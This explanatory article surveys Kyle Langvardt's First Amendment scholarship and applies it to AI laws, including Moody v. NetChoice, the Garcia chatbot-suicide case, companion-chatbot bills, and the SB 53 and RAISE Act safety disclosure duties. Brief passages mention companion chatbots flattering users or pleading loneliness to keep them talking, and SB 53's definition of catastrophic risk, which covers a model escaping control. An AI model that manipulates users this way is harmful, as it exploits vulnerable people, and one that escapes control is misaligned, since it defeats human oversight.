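# Kyle Langvardt on constitutional limits to AI safety regulation

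## Langvardt's work and the First Amendment tests it uses

Kyle Langvardt is a law professor at the University of Nebraska who studies the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. He writes mostly about how it applies to the internet and software, and his main writings deal with 3D-printed weapons, content moderation on social media, habit-forming apps and cryptocurrency. According to the University of Nebraska College of Law, he joined its faculty in July 2020 and received its Schmid Professorship for Excellence in Research for 2024–25. Before joining Nebraska, he studied philosophy at Earlham College and law at the University of Chicago, practiced at a Chicago firm, and taught at Indiana University and the University of Detroit Mercy.

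American states have begun to regulate chatbots, and at least one AI company has gone to court to stop them. The First Amendment matters here because, as Salib (2024) explained in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a law that effectively reduces dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism or cyberattacks must, for technical reasons, limit what AI systems may "say". Langvardt has not addressed in print whether such a law could survive a free speech challenge, and as of late 2026 he appears to have published nothing on generative AI or AI safety law. The Nebraska Law Review's *The Future of Civil Liberties in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a symposium program, lists him on a September 25, 2026 panel about AI's effects on privacy, government surveillance and free speech, but gives only the panel's topic. Others therefore have to infer his likely view of AI safety laws by extending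 to language models what he wrote about other technologies, such as news feeds and 3D-printer files.

### The writings that bear on AI

Langvardt summarizes his work up to 2020 in a curriculum vitae posted by the University of Nebraska College of Law (2020). *The Replicator and the First Amendment* (2015) and *The Doctrinal Toll of "Information as Speech"* (2016) dispute the courts' assumption that computer code is always expression. That assumption bears on any limit on releasing model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology* (2019) surveys ways to regulate interface tricks that draw on behavioral research to drive compulsive use, and weighs the free speech objections that app developers would raise. Makers of companion chatbots could raise the same objections.

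Three more pieces concern large platforms. *Regulating Online Content Moderation* (2018) proposed legislation to hold platforms to free speech norms when they remove posts, but warned that this would require close and permanent government oversight of a private censor. *A New Deal for the Online Public Sphere* (2019) traced false news and polarization mostly to the platforms' advertising business and outlined structural remedies. *Checking Apex Platforms*, a work in progress in 2020, went furthest. It argued that a platform able to structure entire markets is a "nonstate regulator", and that courts should recognize two compelling government interests in checking it: keeping elected and judicial institutions supreme, and stopping the platform from encroaching on liberties in ways the Constitution would forbid to a state. If a court accepted that theory and thought an AI developer had grown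 to the same size, the state would already have the compelling interest that strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, requires, though it would still have to show that its law was narrowly tailored. Langvardt did not apply the theory to AI developers, and he worried that each round of checks on platforms could extend state power in dangerous ways.

Much of Langvardt's work criticizes the growth of First Amendment protection. In his research agenda, he wrote that the First Amendment protects more activities every decade and that the courts have not articulated a clear limit. One result is that ordinary business laws, such as New York's law on credit card surcharges, become vulnerable to constitutional challenge. He called this "First Amendment Lochnerism", after *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a cap on bakers' working hours. The other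 result is dilution, in which judges who must apply speech doctrine to everything start to apply it loosely, and core speech loses protection along with the rest.

He had begun an article, tentatively titled *Speech and Control*, proposing that speech protection not extend to purely "control-oriented communications", such as the constant messages about supply and demand that prevent waste and shortfalls in a supply chain. He thought this limit would clarify borderline cases such as computer code and behavioral nudges. Applied to AI, it would seem to leave unprotected the instructions that software agents send each other to run a warehouse. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot's discussion of an election with a voter.

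Langvardt's later work is more combative. In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle*, he argued that the cryptocurrency industry's free speech arguments "range from weak to frivolous" but still help the industry, because they give its marketing a theme of individual liberty and give courts a reason to read regulators' powers narrowly. An AI developer could benefit from a weak constitutional argument in the same two ways.

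Since 2024 he has also written about platform laws with Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota, chiefly about the Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice*. Before the case was argued, they set out their position in *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly*. After the decision, *Moody v. NetChoice is a Blow to Silicon Valley’s Litigation Strategy* (Langvardt and Rozenshtein, 2024) described it as a setback for industry lawsuits. Their article "Beyond the Editorial Analogy" followed in February 2025. The editorial analogy is the argument that a technology company selecting or shaping content has the same rights as a newspaper editor, and they want courts to look instead at a law's practical effects on users' communications (University of Nebraska College of Law, *Langvardt’s article published in Journal of Free Speech Law*, 2025).

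### How a court tests a law

A judge who hears a free speech claim first decides coverage, meaning whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all. In AI law, the usual example is whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, recounted that the first court to face the question said at an early stage that it was "not prepared" to hold that it does, and the case settled before the court answered more fully. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected speech, while Salib thinks AI outputs are not. If the state wins on coverage, it needs only a rational reason for its law, and the court does not reach the later questions. The Supreme Court's general direction favors Lyons. Bhagwat, in *When Speech Is Not “Speech”*, observed that the justices appear to define speech broadly enough to include all forms of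 communication and information sharing, a trend Langvardt complains about.

If the First Amendment applies, the judge asks whether the rule is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A Nebraska statute, LB 525, requires operators of AI chatbots to take measures against sexually explicit output and simulated romantic innuendo, according to the McCook Gazette's *Nebraska lawmakers and educators wrestle with AI’s growing influence*. A Colorado bill would ban chatbots from giving mental or physical health advice. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reported in April that the state's House had passed it. Both rules are content-based on their face, since an official has to read what the chatbot wrote to know whether the operator broke them. A cap on the hours per day that a minor may spend with any chatbot, regardless of topic, would be content-neutral.

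The answer usually determines which test applies. Content-based limits on protected speech face strict scrutiny, the hardest test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Colorado would have to show that protecting people from bad medical advice is a compelling interest, which is plausible, and that nothing milder would work. The second would be difficult because milder options are easy to imagine, such as a warning or a ban limited to advice on dangerous doses. Content-neutral rules mostly face intermediate scrutiny, a milder test which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The cap on minors' hours would have a fair chance of passing it.

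Courts apply separate doctrines to compelled disclosures and prior restraints. Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to state or publish information, and courts judge it more leniently when the information is commercial, factual and uncontroversial. The Nebraska statute, for example, requires operators to tell minors they are talking to an AI, and the Colorado bill has a similar requirement for users generally. A prior restraint is a rule that forbids speech before publication or requires permission to publish it, and courts presume such rules invalid. A statute that made developers obtain a state license before posting model weights online would be open to challenge as a prior restraint, provided that posting weights is speech.

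After choosing a test, the judge decides whether the law passes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) describes this step as comparing the importance of the government's interest with how closely the rule fits that interest. The Supreme Court does not always follow this sequence. In some cases about editorial decisions, it has declared the government's intrusion invalid without choosing a test.

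How much of a law a court can strike down depends on the kind of lawsuit. A facial challenge targets the whole law, while an as-applied challenge targets only its use in a particular case. A facial challenger must ordinarily show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances, or that it lacks any plainly legitimate sweep. Free speech cases allow an easier route, called overbreadth, in which the challenger must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones.

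A dispute over "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to undress the people in them, shows what the difference between facial and as-applied rulings could mean for AI. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) wrote in July that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block Minnesota's ban on the technology. Masnick has no sympathy for the tools but considers the ban hopelessly overbroad. If a court agreed and struck it down on its face, the state could not enforce it against anyone, including the makers of undressing apps. An as-applied ruling could exempt one legitimate image editor and leave the ban in force against the apps that prompted it.

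### Four ways to protect an algorithm

Langvardt's work that comes nearest to AI in general is *Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms* (2020), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on law and algorithms. The chapter is about coverage, meaning whether and when the First Amendment should shield algorithms from regulation. He distinguished at least four kinds of constitutional protection and thought they had almost nothing in common. His summary in the University of Nebraska College of Law vitae lists four arguments: algorithms might be protected because they utter speech, because they are speech, because people can use them as props or illustrations in support of speech, or because they are communications technologies. He presented these as arguments to evaluate, and listing them did not commit him to any.

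Each argument suits a different kind of AI rule, though the matching below extends Langvardt's list to rules he did not discuss.

A developer challenging limits on outputs, such as Colorado's proposed ban on health advice, would argue that algorithms utter speech and that the First Amendment protects the text on the user's screen. The developer would still have to say whose speech it is, since the model has no constitutional rights.

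The claim that algorithms are speech concerns the program itself rather than its output. It would help a developer who wants to publish code or weights that the government wants withheld. The claim is weakest for functional code, meaning code considered for what it makes a machine do rather than what it tells a human reader. Model weights are especially hard to treat as speech, even compared with other code, because a person who reads the numbers learns almost nothing from them.

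Someone who uses an algorithm as a prop in an argument has a narrower claim. Suppose a researcher publishes a small model alongside a paper to demonstrate that a common safeguard fails. A ban on releasing such models would hamper the researcher's argument, and a court could exempt the demonstration without deciding that models in general are speech. This claim is best suited to an as-applied challenge, and it would do little to help a company that releases a model as a product.

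The last argument treats the algorithm as a communications technology, closer to a printing press than to a pamphlet. It fits rules about who may use a chatbot and on what terms, such as age limits or a requirement that a model pass safety tests before the public gets access. The interest at stake belongs to the people who write, read and learn with the tool, so the size of the burden on them would matter more than anything the developer wanted to express.

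If Langvardt is right that these forms of protection are nearly unrelated, a ruling on one should not decide the others. For example, a ruling that chatbot answers are speech would leave open whether a state may restrict the release of model weights. A judge should therefore ask which of the four a company is relying on, because "AI is speech" could mean any of them.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Moody v. NetChoice*

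The case Langvardt has written about most since 2024 is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a social media case in which the Supreme Court justices began to discuss algorithms and AI. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to curtail content moderation, which the Court described as filtering, prioritizing and labeling users' posts. Florida's law barred platforms from banning political candidates and from demoting posts by candidates or "journalistic enterprises". Texas's law barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from restricting posts based on viewpoint. NetChoice, a technology trade group, and a second industry association brought facial challenges to both laws. One federal appeals court kept most of the disputed Florida rules on hold. Another let the Texas rules stand, reasoning that they probably did not restrict protected speech and would survive intermediate scrutiny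 even if they did.

On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court voted 9–0 to set aside both rulings and send the cases back, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion rested on the rules for facial challenges. The arguments had focused on Facebook's News Feed and similar feeds, but the laws seemed to cover more, perhaps including direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. Without a record on those uses, no court could compare the laws' unconstitutional applications with their constitutional ones.

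Kagan then added remarks on content moderation to guide the lower courts. She wrote that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices protected by the First Amendment when they use their written standards to decide which posts to display in their main feeds, and in what order. She also rejected Texas's purpose, because a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The Texas rules would therefore fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to those feeds.

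The weight of these remarks is disputed. Only five justices, including Kagan, joined her opinion in full. Justice Samuel Alito, writing also for Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, called this part "nonbinding dicta", meaning statements that the decision did not need. He also questioned whether all content moderation deserves protection, particularly when AI carries it out, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025). Langvardt and Rozenshtein report that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full, distinguished between two kinds of algorithm. She thought that an algorithm implementing a content policy designed by people probably has protection, but she was unsure about one that merely shows users more of what they have already engaged with.

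A language model does not fit neatly on either side of Barrett's line. Its developer can point to written guidelines and to training meant to enforce them, which looks like human policy. A state can answer that no person chose the sentence a user received. The law professor Jack Balkin, on the blog Balkinization (2025), concluded that the Court understood the importance of the problem but did not yet have the tools to solve it. He also noted that the justices assumed, without deciding, that the lenient test for compelled commercial disclosures might extend to transparency rules for platforms, although newspapers normally do not have to justify their editorial choices to the state.

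Masnick (2026), in *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey*, reported in June that the Florida trial judge who first blocked the law five years earlier had refused to rule for either side without a trial.

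## Rules on what a model may say and how it may treat users

When Justice Kagan wrote in *Moody* that platforms make protected choices in their main feeds, she drew on older cases about newspapers, cable operators and parades. Langvardt had argued against the newspaper comparison since 2020. Heather Whitney had already criticized it in a 2018 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which described the analogy as "a remarkably effective shield" for Google and other companies in court, mostly against small plaintiffs who often had no lawyer. If courts extend the comparison to chatbots, a state that tells a developer what its model may say will face roughly the same constitutional limits as a state that tells a newspaper what to print.

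### Why the newspaper comparison fails at scale

Langvardt accepts the comparison for actual newspapers. In *Can the First Amendment Scale?* (2021), he agreed that leaving private editors alone promotes free speech when they handle a fairly small amount of material. But Facebook handles millions of third-party items a day, and at that scale the same hands-off rule gives a few companies unchecked power to censor. In *Platform Speech Governance and the First Amendment* (2020), he had called this result absurd because it turns a guarantee of free speech into a license for a handful of executives to govern public debate.

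His alternative was to judge a law on the dominant platforms' content policies by its downstream effects on what users can say. He acknowledged that courts would have to weaken the idea of editorial freedom and give up part of their role in defining free speech law. At worst, they would have to weaken traditional guarantees to cope with viral, advertising-driven discourse. This concession is in some tension with his complaint elsewhere that judges are already diluting speech doctrine. He hoped that regulators would instead find content-neutral measures that slow online speech down and reduce the need for censorship.

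"Beyond the Editorial Analogy", Langvardt's 2025 article with Rozenshtein, turned this into a method for lower courts. According to The Regulatory Review, the two thought those courts were free to adopt it because, like Justice Alito, they read Kagan's remarks on moderation as nonbinding. They also thought content moderation was too varied for a single label. Platforms remove posts, suspend accounts, and promote some material while burying the rest, so a judge who must call all of this "editing" or "not editing" will get some of it wrong.

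They would have the judge compare the burden a particular rule puts on expression with the government's reason for it, weighing three interests. The platform's interest depends on its size and how it presents itself, so a niche site with a viewpoint has a stronger claim than a huge one that poses as a public square. Users have an interest in reaching an audience, which may conflict with the platform's interest. The general public has an interest in hearing worthwhile speech without being distracted by hate speech and disinformation.

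This method can lead a judge to strike down a law even when the judge has little sympathy for the company. In their essay before *Moody*, Langvardt and Rozenshtein called the goals of Texas and Florida compelling in principle and the platforms' own First Amendment interest weak, but still concluded that both laws were unconstitutional. They imagined a platform in Texas that carries news of an incident of ethnic violence. Viewpoint neutrality would require it to also carry posts that deny or praise the incident, and to keep placing advertisements beside them. A company that depends on advertising would probably remove the whole subject. The enforcement rules added to the pressure, because one violation was enough for an injunction, and a winning plaintiff recovered legal fees while a winning platform did not. Florida's law, read literally, seemed to forbid a platform from honoring a user's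 decision to block a candidate during a campaign.

### Carrying the test over to a chatbot

Langvardt wrote all of this about companies that host other people's posts. Applying it to a model that generates text is an inference, and it fits such a model only partly.

Langvardt's worry about concentrated private power carries over fairly well to chatbots. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, cites a 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans said they use AI to find information. A handful of developers write the guidelines behind the leading models. But Facebook has power over speakers because it can remove their posts. When a chatbot refuses a question, it doesn't remove anyone else's message, and the user can try another model. Chatbot users have a smaller interest as speakers, limited to their prompts and whatever they draft with the tool, and a larger interest as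 readers. The developer's own speech interest looks stronger than Facebook's at first, because a chatbot's answer has no other human author, but it is disputed whether the developer is speaking at all.

For AI, the most useful part of the method is considering how companies respond to a law. New York's bill S7263 would bar a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that could amount to practicing medicine, law or another licensed profession. A cautious developer would have its model refuse to explain a statute or survey the treatments for a disease, and Barthold points out that people who cannot afford a professional would lose the most. He relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop because he would respond by stocking fewer books. Barthold defends the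 editorial right that Langvardt wants to weaken, but both consider how a law changes what companies do.

### Justice Barrett's question and the *Garcia* case

In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Barrett considered a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply tell it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether any human with First Amendment rights has made an "inherently expressive" choice if a language model decides what counts as hateful. In the passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, she said only that the way platforms use such technology "might have constitutional significance". In *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, the privacy group EPIC likewise tied the protection in *Moody* to making and enforcing content guidelines.

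Barrett's question came up for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A teenage boy died by suicide after talking with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and his mother sued the company. The company argued that the public has a right to receive ideas from AI, whether or not any speaker has rights. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," she wrote. Citing Barrett, she thought a chatbot's outputs appeared to lack human choice in the same way. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the point.

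Conway's order was the early-stage ruling that Lyons recounted, and it does not bind other courts. Barthold complains that judges have treated a question raised in the concurrence as if it were an answer. He names two more 2025 decisions that relied on the concurrence, both about social media. One is the federal appeals court ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, and the other is a ruling in a North Carolina suit against TikTok.

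Barrett imagined an AI judging other people's posts on a one-word instruction, but many chatbot developers have written guidelines that are far more detailed. By her reasoning, a developer that closely specifies its model's behavior should have a stronger First Amendment claim than one that trains a companion chatbot simply to hold users' attention.

### Whether anyone is speaking

Salib shares Conway's doubt but argues for it more carefully, by asking who could be communicating when a model answers. He rules out the developer, because developers build these systems to say nearly anything and cannot predict what a given prompt will produce. If someone asks a model for its favorite number, almost every possible answer is one its programmers would not give themselves. He argues that developers no more speak through their models than parents speak through their children. He also rules out the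 user, who asks in order to get something new. The model itself has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the humans in it, so attributing the output to a company adds no protection.

Barthold replies that developers do shape a model's output by choosing the training data, setting the objectives and building the guardrails. When Google's Gemini image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. The Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade in *Hurley* (1995) even though they combined many voices without editing each one. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and photographers rely on a camera to produce most of the image. For Barthold, it is enough for protection that a person made a choice somewhere in the process and that the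 product is expressive.

The Gemini episode is weaker evidence than Langvardt makes it. People also blame a carmaker for bad brakes, which shows that the company controls its product but not that it meant to say something. The parade and the paintings are better examples, but in both a person set out to make a particular expressive work. It is harder to describe a general-purpose model that writes tax advice and limericks on request that way.

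Barthold's better argument rests on the user's rights instead of the developer's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court relied on the addressee's rights to strike down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He argues that if people have a right to read foreign propaganda, they also have a right to read a chatbot's output.

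Salib agrees that readers have a constitutional interest in AI outputs but disagrees about its strength. He puts listening, along with tools that help people speak, in an outer zone of the First Amendment where the test is intermediate scrutiny or something milder. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) gives Salib some support, because American academics had a right to receive a Belgian Marxist's ideas but the government could still keep the man out of the country. Barthold calls that case "a wash". *Lamont* is closer to a law that suppresses political ideas from a chatbot, and Salib would have difficulty explaining why such a law deserves a lenient test. *Lamont* is much less relevant to a law against recipes for nerve agents.

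Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, in *Constructing AI Speech* (2024), object to how lawyers pose the problem. They argue that much of what people attribute to the technology comes from the choice of legal frame. Free speech law is built around speakers with intentions, so a machine that has none is hard to place. The lack of a human author causes no such trouble in consumer protection law, which deals with businesses and customers, or in risk regulation, which deals with hazards. This explains why the debate seems stuck, but a legislature cannot avoid the First Amendment by choosing another frame. Barthold makes this point in reply to those who call chatbots products, arguing that books and films are products too, and that a state's power to regulate a chatbot's cybersecurity or energy use does not give it power over what the chatbot says.

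Langvardt has not taken a side. His writing on platforms suggests that he would resist Barthold's argument for treating developers as editors, at least for the largest ones, but would still want courts to ask how a rule burdens users. That puts him closest to Salib's outer zone. Langvardt's co-author Rozenshtein wrote in 2023 that regulating AI would have major consequences for users "as speakers and as listeners", a view Salib considered broadly compatible with his own account.

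### Features that keep users talking

Some rules for chatbots deal more with how the product keeps people using it than with what it says. Langvardt (2019), in *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology*, compared app developers to slot machine designers, who try to maximize "time on device". He reported that people spent about five hours a day on their phones, more than most of them wanted, and that a substantial minority developed problems similar to compulsive gambling.

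The Regulatory Review's *Put the Phone Down* (2019) recounted his remedies, which ranged from mild to intrusive. Apps could carry warnings and report how long a person had used them. Timers that companies hide in settings menus could be on by default. Regulators could ban features such as bright red notification badges, or require breaks after long use. They could also remove the incentive by limiting targeted advertising or capping each user's spending, for instance at $100 a month.

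Langvardt expected First Amendment challenges and thought it unclear how much of this regulation would survive them, because courts have treated social media, video games and computer code as protected expression. He argued that well-drafted rules would restrict very little of companies' expression. A company that had to remove its red badge could still publish everything it wanted to say. Users might benefit, because they could deliberate more with less distraction. He also held that government should not prohibit activities because it disapproves of them, and should aim only to make designs less manipulative so that users choose more freely.

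Eugene Volokh rejects the premise that little is lost by giving up these features. In a 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argued that infinite scrolling and similar features may harm some people but please most, and that restricting them must require far more justification than talk of addiction and dopamine. Companies have had some success with this kind of argument. The law firm MSK reported that, in a game-addiction suit against Roblox, the court held that the company's own characters, skins and game creation tools were protected expression. Langvardt would have to answer that a notification badge is less expressive than a character, an argument the Roblox ruling leaves open.

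The line is harder to find with companion chatbots, because much of what keeps a user talking is what the chatbot says. A daily streak or a late-night notification resembles the features Langvardt discussed, but a companion can also keep users engaged by flattering them or saying it will be lonely if they leave. Michigan's bill SB 760 would prohibit making a chatbot available to minors if it is "foreseeably capable" of prioritizing validation of a user's beliefs. Barthold objects that this is vague and singles out an idea. He is probably right that a court would call it content-based, like Nebraska's rule on romantic innuendo.

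Bills in Minnesota and Virginia and the federal GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots with human-like features. Barthold expects such bans to fail strict scrutiny under *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, even though players take part in the violence. Langvardt's 2019 article offers little support for the bans, because he wanted users to have more control over the product and these bills would take it away from minors, including teenagers who use it for roleplay or religious discussion.

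### Three rules put through the tests

The results below are inferences from Langvardt's method and from the ordinary tests.

Suppose first that a state bars developers from letting a model give step-by-step instructions for making a biological or chemical weapon. On Salib's view, nobody's protected speech is at stake, and the rule should easily pass a lenient test. If the output is protected speech, the rule is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. The state's interest in preventing mass death is compelling, and milder measures such as warnings would not work because the danger comes from the rare reader who wants the weapon. The state's greater risk is that a court applies *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, which protects advocacy of crime unless it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A recipe that someone follows six months later would not meet the imminence requirement,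 though the state can answer that a recipe is not advocacy.

Under Langvardt's method, the drafting would matter most. If developers faced heavy damages for a single leaked answer, they would have their models refuse ordinary chemistry questions, much as platforms in Texas would have dropped the subject of ethnic violence. A rule that covered only operational detail, required fault, and exempted legitimate research would barely affect most users and would probably survive constitutional review.

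A ban on "harmful misinformation" would probably not survive a First Amendment challenge. It is content-based, and because officials would decide which contested claims are false, it could easily become a ban on viewpoints. The Supreme Court protected even lies about military honors in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), and the state could publish corrections instead. Langvardt and Rozenshtein would count the public's interest in avoiding disinformation in the law's favor, but they would also consider how developers would respond. Developers would likely stop their models from discussing vaccines, elections and wars. *Moody* would not protect the law from a facial challenge, because the law's main applications would be unconstitutional. Even on Salib's view, it would be hard to argue that such a loose term closely fits any particular harm. A state would do better with a narrow rule against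 a specific deception. Barthold, who opposes most chatbot bills, accepts that a state could forbid chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a professional license.

The third rule limits features that prolong use. Suppose it bans streak rewards and unprompted messages urging a user to return, and requires a session timer that is on by default but that adults can switch off. If the rule applies regardless of topic, a court would probably treat it as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Under Langvardt's method, the most important point is that users would keep access to every answer. The state would still need evidence about chatbots, because his 2019 figures concern phones and Volokh is right that a general assertion of addiction proves little. With that evidence, the rule would have a good chance of being upheld. If the legislature also banned companions from expressing sadness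 when a user says goodbye, the state would have to defend that clause under strict scrutiny because it regulates what the model says.

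## Mandatory safety testing and disclosure

Instead of dictating a model's answers, a state can require the developer to test the model or to publish information about its dangers. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen regulates conduct, much as a crash-test rule does for carmakers, and ordinarily needs only a rational basis. Requiring developers to publish the results compels speech, so a court has to apply one of the tests for compelled disclosure. It could therefore uphold the testing requirement but strike down the publication requirement.

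Some testing rules come closer to regulating speech. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes SB 1119, a law signed in September that requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. An operator could argue that auditing a chatbot's words controls them. A rule that bars release until a model passes tests also raises the problem of licensing.

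### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, and how they use outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

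SB 53 regulates conduct by requiring large developers to follow the procedures they chose themselves. It does not prescribe a particular test or a passing score. Its speech duties are more extensive. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, to that office within 15 days.

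New York's RAISE Act copies much of this language. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and lets the state attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

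SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no company appears to have brought a First Amendment suit against it or New York's RAISE Act. Both laws could face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

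### Attacking a whole statute after *Moody*

A company that objected to SB 53 would probably want a court to strike down the whole law before the state enforced it. Technology companies have often won early rulings like this. In their July 2024 Lawfare article, Langvardt and Rozenshtein argued that *Moody* had made such rulings much harder to win by requiring anyone who challenges a law on its face to account for all of its applications.

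They thought as-applied challenges would serve the industry poorly. A ruling that protects one feature may not cover its replacement, so a product that keeps changing "is protected only until it shapeshifts again". They also expected *Moody* to improve the law, because judges who look mainly at a statute's worst hypothetical uses produce rulings about what governments cannot do, and legislatures learn little about what they can do.

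Langvardt and Rozenshtein were writing about online platforms, and later rulings have borne them out only in part. Their article mentioned a Mississippi trial judge who had endorsed a facial challenge to an age-verification law even after *Moody*. The Fifth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, vacated that judge's injunction and ordered the factual analysis that *Moody* requires. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a different case from the 2025 decision of the same name, the Ninth Circuit reviewed California's design code for online services that children use. Six weeks after *Moody*, it sent much of the code back for fuller analysis but continued to block a duty to write risk reports. A law that demands the same report from every company raises much the same speech question each time, so a challenger has less need to survey its applications.

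SB 53 would probably divide similarly. A company challenging the entire law would have to explain what is wrong with its whistleblower protections and its ban on materially misleading safety claims, which look constitutional in most applications. *Moody* would be less of an obstacle if the company challenged only the published risk summaries.

Langvardt and Rozenshtein wanted the platforms to win "but narrowly". In their essay before *Moody*, they explained that they meant a ruling that left room for better-drafted laws. They thought such laws should require some showing of fault and more than a single violation, give companies explicit safe harbors, and prevent officials from using lawsuits to pressure them. They rejected both NetChoice's near-total protection for content moderation and the position of two Republican members of the Federal Communications Commission, who would have let government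 impose nondiscrimination duties on large platforms without any clear limit.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have some of these features. SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits. But both laws penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in its framework.

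Neither piece discusses compelled disclosure, although the Florida and Texas laws also required platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. In 2019, Langvardt proposed that habit-forming apps carry warnings and report time spent, which suggests he has some sympathy for simple factual disclosures. It is hard to tell from these proposals whether he would accept a duty to publish risk assessments.

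### When the state may make a company speak

Courts have three tests for compelled disclosure. The most lenient comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising. It lets the state require commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and are not unduly burdensome. The middle test, from *Central Hudson*, is intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech. It requires that the disclosure directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The third test, strict scrutiny, usually applies when the required speech is not commercial, and the state usually loses.

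Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts used to review most factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down California's required notices at crisis pregnancy centers, partly because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit still upheld a city's required warning about cell phone radiation the next year. Courts later struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Courts may strike down AI warnings for the same reason, since experts disagree about many of the risks that SB 53 covers.

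In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws that made companies write about contested content. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, one of them, AB 587, made platforms report how their terms of service defined and addressed categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, with statistics on the posts they flagged. The court applied strict scrutiny because the state had chosen politically fraught categories and required companies to address them. But it suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies.

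The other was the children's design code. Its reports required businesses to "opine on and mitigate" the risk that children would see harmful content, and the court again applied strict scrutiny. California has since replaced the code with requirements that WilmerHale calls similar but stricter.

The Ninth Circuit drew a clearer line on November 9, 2026, in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court treated reports of emissions from large companies' own operations and the energy they buy as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and let the state require them. It found two other requirements likely unconstitutional under strict scrutiny. One covered emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties. The other required companies to assess their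 climate-related financial risks, which meant predicting future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

The evidence also differed. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court credited studies finding that requiring companies to report their own emissions cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. The state had no comparable evidence for third-party emissions. The panel was divided and ruled only on the likely outcome, so the result could change. The trial court must also decide whether the rest of the emissions law can stand without the third-party requirement. SB 53 could face the same question if a court struck down one of its disclosure clauses.

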